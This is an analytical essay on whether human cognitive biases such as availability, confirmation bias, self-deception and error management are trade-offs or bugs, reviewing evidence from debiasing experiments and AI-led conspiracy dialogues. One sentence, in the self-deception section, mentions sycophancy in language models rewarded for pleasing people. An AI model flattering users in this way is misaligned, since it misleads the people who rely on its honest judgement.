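The conflict between performance and flexibility is the closest to Kruel's first two steps. An animal that eats many foods has to recognize more kinds of cue and remember more about its surroundings. Since its attention and memory are limited, ecologists expect it to make more mistakes than a specialist looking for its one food. Several studies, mostly of insects, have found this, but others have not. In some models, specialists evolve only under particular conditions, such as when mistakes do little harm.

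The nearest parallel in people is a pattern that the psychologist Charles Spearman described in 1927. People with low general intelligence tend to do poorly on every kind of mental test, while people with high intelligence tend to do much better on some kinds than on others. Del Giudice and Crespi take this as a possible sign of specialization, but warn that it may not apply to artificial agents. So there is rather little evidence for the trade-off that Kruel needs most. That trade-off also depends on attention and memory being scarce, and engineers can often give a machine more memory.

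One reason efficiency and flexibility conflict is that habits take less effort than planning but adapt more slowly to change. Two delivery drivers might both know the fastest way across a city. One has learned by trial and error which way to turn at each junction, and now does it without thinking. The other keeps a map in his head and works out the route each morning, which takes more time, memory and attention. If a bridge closes, the driver with the map can cross it off and find a new route at once. The other has to learn again, junction by junction, and may keep heading for the bridge out of habit.

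Computer scientists call learning like the first driver's *model-free*, because it uses no model of the world, and learning like the second's *model-based*. The human brain seems to use both, so it has to choose between them and will sometimes choose wrongly. When a driver continues towards a closed bridge, his error comes from the same model-free learning that saved him from having to plan on other mornings.

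Engineers can reduce this conflict. *Simplicity versus adaptability*, an article from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, describes an AI model that builds its plans from habits. It can pursue goals it has never trained for by combining behaviours it already knows, without having to consider every possible action. Jun Tani, who leads the research unit, still describes the result as a "balance or trade-off" between flexible and habitual behaviour.

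The framework covers a single system with a fairly well-defined function. It does not directly apply when several systems with different functions compete and share no standard of success. This limit matters for Kruel's argument because a general mind may be in that position. The framework also takes the system's function as given, so it cannot supply the missing argument that keeping the same goals has a drawback.

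### What would refute the view

Critics can object that someone will think of a benefit for any flaw. Forgetting clears out useless memories, overconfidence encourages people to try things, and stubbornness helps them finish. A framework with four broad properties makes this even easier, because whenever two of them improve together, its defenders can suggest that a third got worse as a result.

Del Giudice and Crespi discuss two cases of this kind. In the first, people with higher IQs tend to use less energy in the brain while solving problems, especially easy ones, although better performance should take more energy. Del Giudice and Crespi favour the explanation that these people have more intact and better-insulated nerve fibres. In the second, simple rules of thumb sometimes predict better than methods that use all the available information. They answer that each rule works only in a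 particular kind of environment, so it gains accuracy by losing flexibility. Both explanations may well be right, and researchers have measured the condition of the nerve fibres. But if people can choose the third property, such as nerve condition or flexibility, after seeing the result, no result can count against explanations of this kind.

Defenders of a trade-off can avoid this by deciding which systems are buildable and which properties are relevant before they see the result. One buildable system with less of the flaw that is no worse on any relevant property would then refute their claim.

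Once both lists are fixed, the trade-off view is easier to refute than the bug view. Critics who call a flaw a bug claim only that some better system is possible, and years of failure to build one would not refute them.

Psychologists can also test a trade-off within one person. When they offer people a larger reward for answering quickly, accuracy falls, which is good evidence that speed and accuracy conflict. A researcher who thinks base-rate neglect saves doctors time could run a similar test. She could list other decisions that might get worse without it, train some doctors to ask how common a disease is, and see whether they became slower or did worse on anything she had listed. If they didn't, her explanation would fail. She could then propose another benefit, but she would have to test that too.

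Showing that two properties conflict in general doesn't show that a particular flaw results from that conflict. Speed and fuel economy conflict in cars, but a flat tyre makes a car both slower and less economical. Similarly, a brain could face every trade-off in the table and still have flaws that bring it no benefit.

It can be hard to tell whether a flaw is part of a trade-off or just a defect. Some neural networks that recognize objects very accurately will misidentify a picture after someone changes a single pixel. Del Giudice and Crespi see this as consistent with a trade-off between performance and robustness. But people recognize objects well and may not notice the changed pixel, so accurate recognition does not seem to require this weakness. The human visual system may have given up something else for its robustness, or the networks may just have a defect that could be fixed without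 making them worse in other ways.

Kruel's claim is harder to test than these, because he says only that bias "might partly" be a trade-off. Even if nine out of ten human biases turned out to be bugs, he could still be right about the tenth. To test his idea, someone has to choose a particular bias, say what benefit it is supposed to provide, and look for a system that gets the same benefit without the bias.

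## The view that each flaw must be judged separately

Marcus thinks the human mind is clumsily built, and Kruel thinks some of its clumsiness may be a trade-off for generality. Each could be right about some flaws and wrong about others. One way to find out which is to ask why evolution left each flaw in place.

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) turned this question into a method. The paper is about human enhancement, the use of drugs, genetic changes or other interventions to improve healthy people. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) revised the method and some of its examples in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*.

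### Why haven't we evolved it already?

The method starts with caution because the human brain, a product of evolution, is more complex than anything engineers have built, and nobody fully understands how it works. Anyone who proposes to improve it with a pill should therefore answer what Bostrom and Sandberg call the *evolutionary optimality challenge*: if the change would be an enhancement, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?"

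The 2021 version compares the challenge to G. K. Chesterton's story of a fence across a road. A reformer who sees no use for the fence should not remove it until he knows why somebody put it there. An enhancement that fails the challenge may still work, and clinical trials could show that it does, but its supporters should look hard for a drawback they have not noticed.

Bostrom and Sandberg describe three kinds of good answer. One is that the trade-offs have changed since our ancestors lived as hunter-gatherers. Their cognitive example is concentration. On the savannah, people who stayed partly aware of their surroundings were more likely to notice a predator, and they had little use for intense concentration. An office worker who has to read a spreadsheet for three hours does need it. A drug that improved her concentration but made her less aware of her surroundings could help her, even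 though the same effects might have been fatal to her ancestors.

Concentration still conflicts with awareness in this example, but the best compromise between them has moved, so someone can gain by adjusting the old balance without being a better engineer than evolution. Mental energy is similar. If thinking harder only meant burning more calories, it would have been dangerous when food was scarce but would be worthwhile for most people today. Bostrom and Sandberg are more wary of drugs that reduce sleep, because sleep seems to do more than save energy. Until researchers know what else it does, they can't tell whether that trade-off has changed too.

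Another kind of answer is *value discordance*, a mismatch between what evolution selects for and what people value. Selection favoured traits that helped our ancestors leave more descendants, but people also want things that don't serve that end. Someone might want to be better at mathematics because she finds it beautiful, even if greater ability would have slightly reduced the number of children her ancestors had.

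Pointing out that evolution did not select for beauty is not enough. If greater mathematical ability had affected reproduction only by making people more useful to their group, selection should have favoured it. The answer works only if someone can say how the ability would have reduced reproduction, and would accept that effect. Otherwise the unknown effect could be a serious medical problem. Bostrom and Sandberg leave the mathematical case hypothetical, but they describe such effects for compassion. More compassionate ancestors might have spared enemies who later attacked them, and their threats of revenge would have been less convincing. Many people today would welcome more of both effects.

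The remaining kind of answer is that evolution could not reach the improvement. Genes code for proteins, which work in water and can exert only weak chemical forces, so animals were unlikely to grow silicon chips to help their brains compute. Evolution can also get stuck, as Marcus argues, on a design that any small change would make worse, even though better designs exist. Or a useful mutation may not have had time to spread. According to Bostrom and Sandberg, a recessive mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% takes about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it. With a 10% advantage, it would take 92 generations.

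They warn that this answer is easy to abuse. It has to cover every way of getting the improvement, not just the one an engineer would prefer. For example, the brain's lack of silicon does not explain why people are bad at mental arithmetic, because neurons might have been able to do it much better. Someone would also have to show why evolution did not make neurons better at it.

These answers were meant for people who want to alter a human being, and they need some adjusting for people building a mind. Mismatched standards and limits on evolution both suggest that a flaw is a bug, because a designer can use other standards and other materials. A changed trade-off is less conclusive, because a designed mind with limited attention will also have to divide it between its task and its surroundings. But its makers can choose the division to suit the job, or perhaps change it between jobs.

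If nobody can answer the challenge for a particular flaw, the flaw is probably doing something useful in the human brain, but it wouldn't necessarily do so in a machine. Someone altering a brain therefore has more reason to worry than someone designing a machine. Genetic engineers once gave mice better memories and found that the mice were also more sensitive to pain. That is a good reason not to try the same thing on people. But the connection between memory and pain may depend on how mouse brains work, and an engineer who gives a computer more memory doesn't have to worry about this side effect.

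### A test of rationality techniques

*The Evolutionary Heuristic and Rationality Techniques*, a LessWrong post, applies the challenge to advice on how to think. If a simple mental trick would make people's judgements more accurate, why don't they already use it?

The post gives a convincing answer for the availability heuristic. A hunter-gatherer who heard that a lion had eaten someone was probably hearing about a member of his own band or a neighbouring one, so he was right to watch out for lions. An American who hears about a shark attack may be hearing about the only one that year in a country of 300 million people, because news organizations choose the most sensational stories. The shortcut used to work fairly well, but looking up the statistics now works better because the source of the stories has changed.

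The same reasoning supports large experiments. A band of 50 people could not run a trial with 1,000 subjects, and with no printing press to spread the results, even a smaller trial might not have been worth the effort. The post makes a similar case for prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. Some readers accepted the evolutionary explanation but doubted that these markets had been shown to work. Their doubt is reasonable, because an explanation of why our ancestors did not use a technique is not evidence that it works.

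The post's author could not see how limits on evolution might apply to a thinking technique. One commenter gave the example of writing things down. Evolution never gave the human body ink or an erasable writing surface, so the inventor of writing could explain why evolution had not already supplied the technique. Another commenter pointed out that people learn most of their reasoning methods from their culture, which has had only a short time to develop good ones.

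The Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, had tested whether people would estimate probabilities better if they first imagined how surprised they would be by each answer, and found that they didn't. An early version of the post took this as what the challenge would predict, since people would already have evolved to use any information in those feelings. A reader replied that very few of our ancestors died because they got a numerical probability wrong, so there was little selection pressure to improve such estimates. He also asked why people had not evolved to make several guesses and average them, which does seem to improve accuracy. The author agreed and rewrote the passage.

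So the challenge first seemed to imply that the technique would fail, and then, after one more fact about our ancestors, that there was plenty of room for improvement. The challenge is a good way to come up with explanations, but they need independent evidence. Another reader, who had spent half a master's thesis on the method, complained that it focuses on a trait's history instead of how the trait works, and that the first often reveals little about the second. This objection matters even more for a designed mind, which will have a different history.

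### When false alarms are cheap

Some flaws may have survived because one kind of mistake did more damage than another. Suppose a walker hears a rustle in the grass. If he jumps back and there is no snake, the false alarm leaves him worse off by $F$ than if he had walked on. If he walks on and there is a snake, the miss leaves him worse off by $M$ than if he had jumped back. Let $p$ be the probability of a snake.

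If he jumps, he loses $F$ whenever there is no snake, so his expected cost is $(1-p)F$. If he walks on, his expected cost is $pM$. He should jump when walking on would be worse:

$$pM>(1-p)F \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\frac{F}{F+M}$$

If the two mistakes are equally bad, he should jump when a snake is more likely than not. If missing a snake is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, he should jump when the chance of a snake is above $1/(1+99)$, or 1%.

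Now suppose that 20 out of every 1,000 rustles are snakes. A walker who always jumps makes 980 mistakes, and one who never jumps makes 20. But if a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 99, the walker who always jumps suffers 980 units of harm and the other suffers 1,980. Always jumping therefore leads to 49 times as many mistakes but about half the harm.

The threshold also falls quickly, from 50% when a miss and a false alarm are equally bad to 10% when a miss is 9 times as bad. Most of the effect therefore comes from differences in how bad the errors are that are not extreme.

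Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, argue that where one mistake regularly did more harm to our ancestors' reproduction than its opposite, selection should have given people a tendency to make the less harmful one. They compare this to a fire alarm, which engineers set to go off too often because a missed fire is worse than a false alarm. In a later chapter, *Biases in Social Judgment*, Haselton and Buss (2003) conclude that showing that people have a bias does not show that anything is wrong with them.

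Their main examples come from courtship. Like Collins, they suggest that men overestimate women's sexual interest because missing an opportunity was the more harmful mistake. They expect women to underestimate men's commitment, because a woman who trusted a man's false promise of commitment might have had to raise a child alone, while one who doubted a sincere man might only have made him try harder.

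The prediction about women was new, and a study of 217 undergraduates tested it. On a scale from 1 to 7, women gave an average of 4.52 to statements that men avoid commitment, while men gave 3.96. When the statements were about women, the sexes did not differ significantly. The theory predicts this pattern, although the questionnaire's wording was somewhat leading and its questions about men always came first. A second study, with 289 people, changed the wording and the order and found the same bias.

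The first study gave weaker support to the prediction about men. Men saw more sexual interest than women did in behaviour such as smiling at someone at a party, with averages of 3.70 and 3.39, but they saw more of it in both sexes. Haselton and Buss's theory explains why men would overestimate women's interest, but not other men's. The result therefore fits at least as well with an older theory that men learn to see the whole world in more sexual terms. Haselton and Buss had also predicted that men would judge their own sisters accurately, since a sister was never a missed opportunity. In the second study they reported a condition in which men's bias was corrected, which is harder to explain with the older theory.

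Neither comparison directly shows who is wrong because, as Haselton and Buss point out, nobody can objectively measure a stranger's intentions. Women may understate their own interest to protect their reputations, and men may think too well of other men. If the women in the first study were right about men, their answers were not biased.

### Caution without false belief

McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, accept that people should make the less harmful kind of mistake more often, but deny that this requires anyone to believe something false. The walker who always jumps can know that only 2% of rustles are snakes and still jump, because 2% is above his threshold of 1%. Their own example is a film star who knows that 2% of women would welcome his advances and approaches every woman he meets. He looks overconfident because he gets his face slapped 98% of the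 time, but his beliefs are accurate.

McKay and Efferson therefore distinguish biased behaviour from biased belief. A winnowing machine blows chaff away from wheat, and a farmer can turn down the blower so that it leaves some chaff behind but loses very little wheat. The machine's mistakes are then as lopsided as the walker's, even though it has no beliefs. In their view, a belief is biased in the sense that matters only if it departs systematically from what Bayes' theorem would justify on the available evidence.

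The distinction also makes the evidence harder to interpret. If one man approaches more women than another, he may think that more of them are interested, that rejection hurts less, or that rejection will be less embarrassing at this party. Researchers who see only his behaviour can't tell which. Haselton and Buss did ask people for their judgements, but a rating of 4 out of 7 for a smile is not a probability, so it is hard to tell how far it departs from Bayes' theorem.

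A false belief could still be useful to a mind that cannot adjust how sure it must be before acting. For example, an animal might be able to run away only when it thinks a predator is more likely than not to be there. If failing to flee a real predator is very harmful, the animal will do better if it greatly overestimates the danger, because it has no other way to become more cautious. McKay and Efferson regard this claim as what is truly new in the theory, and say it depends on assuming that evolution could not just give animals accurate beliefs and a sensible threshold. Johnson et al. (2013) argue instead that humans did need to evolve biases to behave adaptively.

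A designed mind could avoid the false belief if its makers let it store probabilities separately from the harm that errors would cause, as in the formula above. Unlike the frightened animal, it could then keep an accurate estimate and use a different threshold for each decision. Someone who believes that most rustles are snakes will jump at the right times, but he will also pay too much for snakebite insurance and refuse to let his children play outside.

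False alarms are a real trade-off. With the same evidence, no person, smoke detector or superintelligent machine can reduce misses without accepting more false alarms. Better evidence can reduce both, but a machine that has to act on uncertain evidence should still favor the less harmful kind of error. An observer who counted its errors without considering how much harm each kind does might easily call it irrational.

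If people inherit their thresholds from ancestors who faced different dangers, some of those thresholds will now be wrong. Fox (2024) proposes that people instead inherit an ability to learn, from experience and from what others tell them, how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other. This ability seems closer to what a designer would want, since a machine that had it could update its thresholds when its circumstances changed.

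### Believing your own lies

Self-deception is a better candidate for a useful false belief, because it may work by changing how other people behave. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed in the 1970s that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others. Liars may get nervous, and they have to keep track of both the truth and their story. Someone who believes the story has neither problem. Yudkowsky's would-be chief, who sincerely overrates himself, fits this proposal. The LessWrong post on rationality techniques also treats people's inflated view of themselves as a case of mismatched standards, since it helps them persuade others of that view and is a nuisance only to someone who prefers the truth.

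Smith, Trivers and von Hippel tested the idea in *Self-Deception Facilitates Interpersonal Persuasion* (2017). They showed people videos of a man behaving well or badly, and offered some of them extra money if they could persuade others that he was likeable, or that he wasn't. Viewers could stop watching whenever they wanted. Those offered the money tended to collect information that supported their case, and came to believe what they were arguing. People who collected information selectively also wrote more persuasive descriptions.

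This shows that one-sided research can help someone persuade, as Trivers would expect. But it doesn't quite show that the false belief itself helped, because a person who has watched mostly flattering videos has more flattering stories to tell, whether or not she has convinced herself.

The main objection is that people may not need to deceive themselves, because others are bad at detecting lies. Bond and DePaulo reviewed lie-detection experiments in 2006 and found that people told truth from lies about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. If liars are rarely caught, believing their own lies would have given them little evolutionary advantage. Trivers and his colleagues reply that most of these experiments involve strangers with little at stake and no chance to ask questions, whereas our ancestors lied to people who had known them for years. That is plausible, but it means the experiments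 with the most data are poor evidence for either side.

A designer has no obvious reason to want a machine that deceives itself, but could create a similar pressure by rewarding it for pleasing people, as sycophancy in language models suggests. The designer would then recreate the mismatch by choosing the wrong standard.

### Reasoning as argument

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber apply a similar idea to reasoning. In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), they argue that people evolved the ability to reason mainly to persuade others and to judge others' arguments, rather than to find the truth on their own. This would explain confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already thinks. A lawyer is more persuasive when she concentrates on her own side's case, and she can leave the opposing case to the other side's lawyer.

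If this account is right, we would expect people to reason lazily when defending their own views and much more carefully when evaluating everyone else's. We would also expect them to do better when they argue in groups, because others will criticise each person's one-sided case.

Mercier and Sperber's best-known evidence uses a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason invented in the 1960s. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show E, K, 4 and 7. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that any card with a vowel has an even number on the other side. Most choose E alone, or E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could. In a 1998 experiment by Moshman and Geil, 9% of students working alone got it right, compared with 75% of groups that discussed it.

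Groups therefore seem to contain reasoning ability that individuals fail to use, but this doesn't show that reasoning evolved for argument. The answer to Wason's puzzle is hard to find but easy to recognize once explained, so a group could succeed whenever one member finds it, whatever reasoning evolved for. Critics also point out that reasoning is useful to people on their own, such as a hunter working out where an animal has gone. On questions without a demonstrable answer, a group that already agrees can talk itself into a more extreme view. Mercier and Sperber expect this too, since nobody in such a group challenges the shared view.

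Even if the evolutionary argument is right about the past, a machine's makers could have one copy look for evidence in favour of a conclusion, another look for evidence against it, and a third decide. The system as a whole need not be one-sided, even though the first two copies would be. Confirmation bias would then be a bug in a machine that reasons alone, but possibly a useful division of labour in one that argues with copies of itself. Nobody can tell from the evolutionary argument whether it would be useful, because that depends on whether two advocates and a judge reach better answers than three balanced investigators with the same computing power.

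### Sorting six biases

Some apparent biases may need no evolutionary justification. In *Adaptive Rationality*, Haselton, Bryant and colleagues (2009) divide the evidence for human bias into heuristics, effects of error management, and artefacts of the experiments. Base-rate neglect could partly belong in the last group, since many more students solved the disease problem when Cosmides and Tooby reworded it. It could also result from changed demands, because hunter-gatherers counted cases and never had to interpret percentages. When two explanations are plausible, Bostrom and Sandberg recommend working out what would follow from each.

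The table sorts six biases by their answer to the evolutionary optimality challenge. A limit on evolution is not the best-supported answer for any of them, though availability would also belong in that category if Marcus turned out to be right about memory.

| Bias | Kind of answer | How secure is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Changed trade-offs: stories once came from nearby, but now come from the news. | Fairly secure. The change is obvious, although it may not explain every case. |
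| Base-rate neglect | Changed trade-offs, or partly an artefact of the wording. | Uncertain. Rewording helps, but it also supplied a missing fact. |
| Overrating oneself | Mismatched standards: sincere boasting may have won support. | Moderate. Selective research helps people persuade, but lies are hard to detect anyway. |
| Confirmation bias | Mismatched standards: one-sided reasoning may help people win arguments. | Weak to moderate. Groups solve some puzzles better, but other theories also predict this. |
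| Men's overestimation of women's sexual interest | Mismatched standards: missed chances may have cost more descendants than rejections did. | Weak to moderate. In the first study, men gave higher ratings to both sexes. |
| Anchoring | No clear answer yet. Adjusting further from a first guess may cost too much effort. | Open. It depends on how much the extra effort costs. |

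## How hard human biases are to change

If a bias is a trade-off for something useful, people should either find it very hard to lose or be worse off when they lose it. Experiments that try to train people out of their biases can test this, because researchers can check whether people who become less biased also become worse at anything else.

A bias that survives training is harder to interpret, because it might persist for several reasons, not all of which involve a trade-off.

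### Why a bias might persist

People may lack the mental capacity to avoid a bias. A car buyer might think that going from 34 to 50 miles per gallon saves more fuel than going from 16 to 20. Over 100 miles, the first change saves about 0.9 gallons and the second saves 1.25, but seeing this takes some arithmetic. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) points out that buyers find it easier when the figures are given in gallons per 100 miles. If capacity is the obstacle, intelligent people should make such errors less often, everyone should make them more often in a hurry, and simplifying the question should help more than teaching people about the error.

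People may also be biased because they never learned the right method, or because they know it but don't habitually use it. In that case, teaching and practice should reduce the bias, even in people of average intelligence, without making them worse at anything else.

A bias may be hard to change because it protects something, such as a friendship, a good opinion of oneself, or old knowledge that a few odd results should not overwrite. If so, we would expect evidence to have the least effect on the beliefs people care about most, and people who change their minds to lose what the bias protected.

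A bias is a trade-off only if it involves this kind of protection or if people's mental capacity is so limited that being accurate would leave too little for other tasks. A bias that exists only because people lack knowledge or practice is a bug.

### A false score that outlived its correction

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, tested whether people would give up a belief when they lost the only evidence for it. They asked 60 female high-school students and 144 female undergraduates to tell genuine suicide notes from fake ones, then gave each a score unrelated to her answers. The scores were 10, 17 or 24 out of 25, according to Changing Minds' online summary, *Belief Perseverance*. The experimenters later explained that they had made the scores up.

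The students' impressions of how good they were at the task largely survived this explanation, although a student who accepts it has learned nothing about her ability and should return to whatever she thought before the test. Other students, who had watched and overheard everything, including the explanation, also largely kept their impressions. Their own self-esteem was not at stake, so a need to protect it can't be the whole reason these impressions last.

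Ross and colleagues suspected that false impressions persist partly because of the way people explain events to themselves. For example, a student who hears that she did well on a task may decide that she is good at understanding people. When she learns that the score was false, she still has that reason to think well of herself. Some students also heard how impressions can persist in this way, which was generally enough to remove their false beliefs about themselves. This suggests that they had lacked knowledge of how impressions persist. But the beliefs were new and concerned an unfamiliar task, and people might hold on much harder to a belief they have had for twenty years.

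### An hour of training

Early attempts to train people out of biases had little success outside particular fields. Weather forecasters judge the chance of rain well, but Morewedge and colleagues note that they are overconfident about general knowledge. Doctors, like their patients, can reverse their choice between treatments when they see the same results given as deaths instead of survivors. Paying people more to be accurate does not reliably help either, because people who don't know how they are biased may only put more effort into the wrong method.

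Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people stay biased because they lack feedback. The forecasters' mixed record fits this suggestion, since forecasters soon find out whether it rained.

Morewedge and colleagues therefore tested training that included feedback. They randomly assigned people in Pittsburgh to watch a 30-minute video or play a computer game for about an hour. Both the video and the game described three biases and ways to reduce them, such as considering other explanations. The game also had players make decisions as amateur detectives, showed them how biased those decisions were, and gave them practice problems.

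The first experiment covered confirmation bias, the bias blind spot (thinking oneself less biased than other people) and the fundamental attribution error (explaining people's behavior by their character when their situation is responsible). In that experiment, 243 people completed the training and 196 took another test eight weeks later. The second experiment covered anchoring, overreliance on representativeness, and projection (assuming that other people think and feel as one does). In this one, 238 people completed the training and 192 took a test twelve weeks later. The table shows how far average bias scores fell.

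| Training | Fall immediately afterwards | Fall at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| First game | 46% | 35% after 8 weeks |
| First video | 19% | 20% after 8 weeks |
| Second game | 32% | 24% after 12 weeks |
| Second video | 26% | 19% after 12 weeks |

The game taught only three of the six kinds of problem in the confirmation bias test, but players also improved on the other three. The video's effect on projection, however, had almost disappeared after twelve weeks.

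Everyone in these experiments received some training, so part of the improvement may have come from taking similar tests more than once. Repeated testing can't explain why the games usually worked better than the videos. Immediately after training, people who had watched a video were better at recognizing biases than people who had played a game, but in the first experiment the game players were much less biased. So people need to learn more than the names of their biases. The games probably worked better because they provided feedback and practice, though they also taught some rules of logic and statistics.

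### A decision outside the laboratory

People might reason well on a test of bias but forget the lesson once they leave. To check for this, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, gave the first game to graduate business students in Paris and observed a decision they made in class, without telling them that the decision was connected to the game.

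The students had to decide whether to enter a racing car in a lucrative race on a cold day. One graph showed engine failures at various temperatures and seemed inconclusive. To see that the engine was almost certain to fail, students had to compare that graph with another showing races without failures. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger.

Of the 108 students who had not yet played the training game, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had. Sellier and colleagues describe trained students as 29% less likely to make the wrong choice, but the drop from 72.2% to 58.8% is a reduction of about 19%, or 13 percentage points. Students who had trained more than six weeks earlier did not do significantly worse than those who had trained within the previous eleven days, but only 57 students had trained that early.

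Students chose their own training sessions instead of being randomly assigned, and some happened to choose one after the class. More careful students might have signed up earlier. To check this, Sellier and colleagues looked at the 94 students who had trained within three days of the class, before or after it. The gap was larger in this group, at 48% to 73%, so early sign-ups by better students probably don't explain the result.

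In their written reasons, trained students gave an average of 1.45 arguments for racing, compared with 2.07 for untrained students. The number of arguments against racing did not differ significantly. Sellier and colleagues conclude that the training worked mainly by making students less inclined to collect reasons for what they already wanted to do, but they add that the students may have written these reasons to justify decisions they had already made.

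Most of the trained students still chose to race. An hour and a half of play reduced the bias but left much of it, and we can't tell from this experiment whether more practice would have removed the rest.

### Does intelligence help?

If limited capacity caused most biases, they should weaken as intelligence rises. Sotala cites a finding that links higher intelligence to less overconfidence and less hindsight bias. An article by Hambrick and Burgoyne, summarized in MindBlog's *A way to change adult behaviors* (2016), therefore overgeneralizes when it claims that people with high IQs are no less prone to irrationality than anyone else.

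Confirmation bias may be different. In the racing case, the wrong decision was not predicted by students' grades, their scores on the GMAT (an admission test for business schools), or a short test of whether people stop to question an answer that seems obvious. Whether students had received the training did predict it. We would expect this if the students had enough mental capacity but lacked a habit. However, graduate business students have been through several rounds of academic selection, so they probably differ less in ability than the general population, and a link between intelligence and confirmation bias could exist but be hard to detect among them.

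Intelligence might even help people defend a mistaken belief, since a clever person can think of more arguments for it. Mercier and Sperber's account of reasoning as a way of winning arguments allows for this. So whether intelligence reduces a bias probably depends on whether people use it to look for the answer or to support the one they already have.

### Arguing with conspiracy theorists

If biases protect something, conspiracy theories should be among the hardest beliefs to change. Many psychologists have thought that people believe them to satisfy emotional needs or show loyalty to a group, so evidence would do little to change their minds. Earlier attempts to correct these beliefs had only modest effects on average, and often had even less effect, or none, on committed believers.

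Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, proposed that the evidence in those corrections had been too weak and too general. They asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why they believed it. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, summarized the theory, and each person rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be true. The model then argued against that person's own reasons over several rounds, while a control group talked to it about something else.

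Belief in the conspiracy theory fell by about 20%, and the drop lasted at least two months. It occurred even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs, and their belief in unrelated conspiracy theories fell too.

In 2026 the journal *Science*, which had published the paper, warned readers about problems with the data. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the public dataset contained stray rows and that the researchers had not applied their screening rules consistently. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people, down from 2,190 in the original paper, and the fall in belief is still about 20% and lasts two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students have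 reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

A fall of 20% leaves most believers believing. Someone who starts at 80 out of 100 would on average end at about 64. If we treat these ratings as probabilities, Bayes' theorem shows how much weight she has given to the model's arguments:

$$\frac{0.80/0.20}{0.64/0.36}=2.25$$

She has revised her belief as if the arguments were only 2.25 times as likely to turn up if the theory were false as if it were true. The evidence against many conspiracy theories is much stronger than that. She may distrust the model, or she may have a reason to keep believing. Robbie Sutton, a psychologist who studies these theories, favours the second explanation. In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, he argues that the longings that led people to such beliefs remain, and compares a conspiracy theory to junk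 food that leaves people hungry.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, ran two more experiments with 2,193 people, removing one feature of the dialogues at a time to find out why they work. The effect survived when they told people that the model would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, halved the length of the model's replies, or replaced the conversation with a single message written for that person. It shrank substantially only when they told the model to persuade people without facts or arguments. People's trust in the model also does not seem to depend on its being a machine. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, reports that it made no difference in an experiment whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a person.

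If evidence is what changes people's minds, the model should be less persuasive when little evidence is available. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, within eleven days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk, an American political activist. Belief fell about 7 points more than in a control group on a 100-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.38 standard deviations, compared with 0.79 and 1.15 in the two original experiments. The smaller effect fits the prediction, though the comparison is rough because the theories and samples were different. The dialogue also worked better than a list of the known facts, probably because the model could respond to each person's own reasons.

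The lasting effects were mixed. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police charged a man with another. The odds of thinking that the truth about the second attempt would stay hidden were about half as high among people who had argued with the model as among the others. But when a gunman attacked a Michigan church after the Kirk experiment, people who had argued with the model were almost exactly as likely as the others to suspect a conspiracy, with a difference of less than half a point out of 100. They still scored about 3 points lower on general belief in conspiracies. So people may learn why one theory is wrong without getting much better at judging the next.

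*The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, Stasielowicz's meta-analysis of 273 results from almost 28,000 people, also suggests that it matters how well an argument fits the belief it targets. According to PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, effects were larger when the arguments addressed the particular beliefs in the questionnaire. Criticizing details such as dates and figures worked better than encouraging general scepticism.

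Facts can also change beliefs tied to political loyalty. Earlier studies had failed to bring Republicans' beliefs about American elections into line with the evidence. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) describes an experiment that gave Republicans much more factual information and found a lasting rise in their belief that the 2020 and 2024 elections were free of widespread fraud.

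These experiments are hard to reconcile with the idea that people ignore evidence whenever a belief matters to them. People might still demand more evidence before changing their minds about a belief they care about than about one they don't. To test this, researchers would have to give people equally strong evidence against both kinds of belief.

### What does a trained person lose?

Reducing a bias through training doesn't by itself show that the bias was a bug, because the training may also have made people worse at something else. Researchers have measured the benefits of training much more carefully than its possible downsides.

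Sellier and colleagues considered whether training might make people abandon useful shortcuts, and answered that their trained students had made better decisions than untrained ones. PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* gives the same answer but notes that it comes from a single field experiment. Trained students were also less confident, which probably made their confidence more accurate, since most of them had made the wrong decision.

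The difficulty is that the racing case rewarded anyone who rejected the tempting option. A student who had simply become more suspicious of every attractive plan would have done well too, and would have paid for it later by turning down good ones. Suppose a share $q$ of tempting plans are bad. Training reduces mistakes about these by 13.4 percentage points, as it did in Paris, but increases mistakes about good plans by $b$ points. The overall change in the percentage of correct decisions is then

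$$13.4\,q-b\,(1-q)$$

If a quarter of tempting plans are bad and both kinds of mistake are equally serious, training does more harm than good when $b$ is above about 4.5. The value of $b$ is unknown because the students did not face a case in which the tempting plan was right. Adding such a case would take little work and would test the trade-off view much better than another case like the first.

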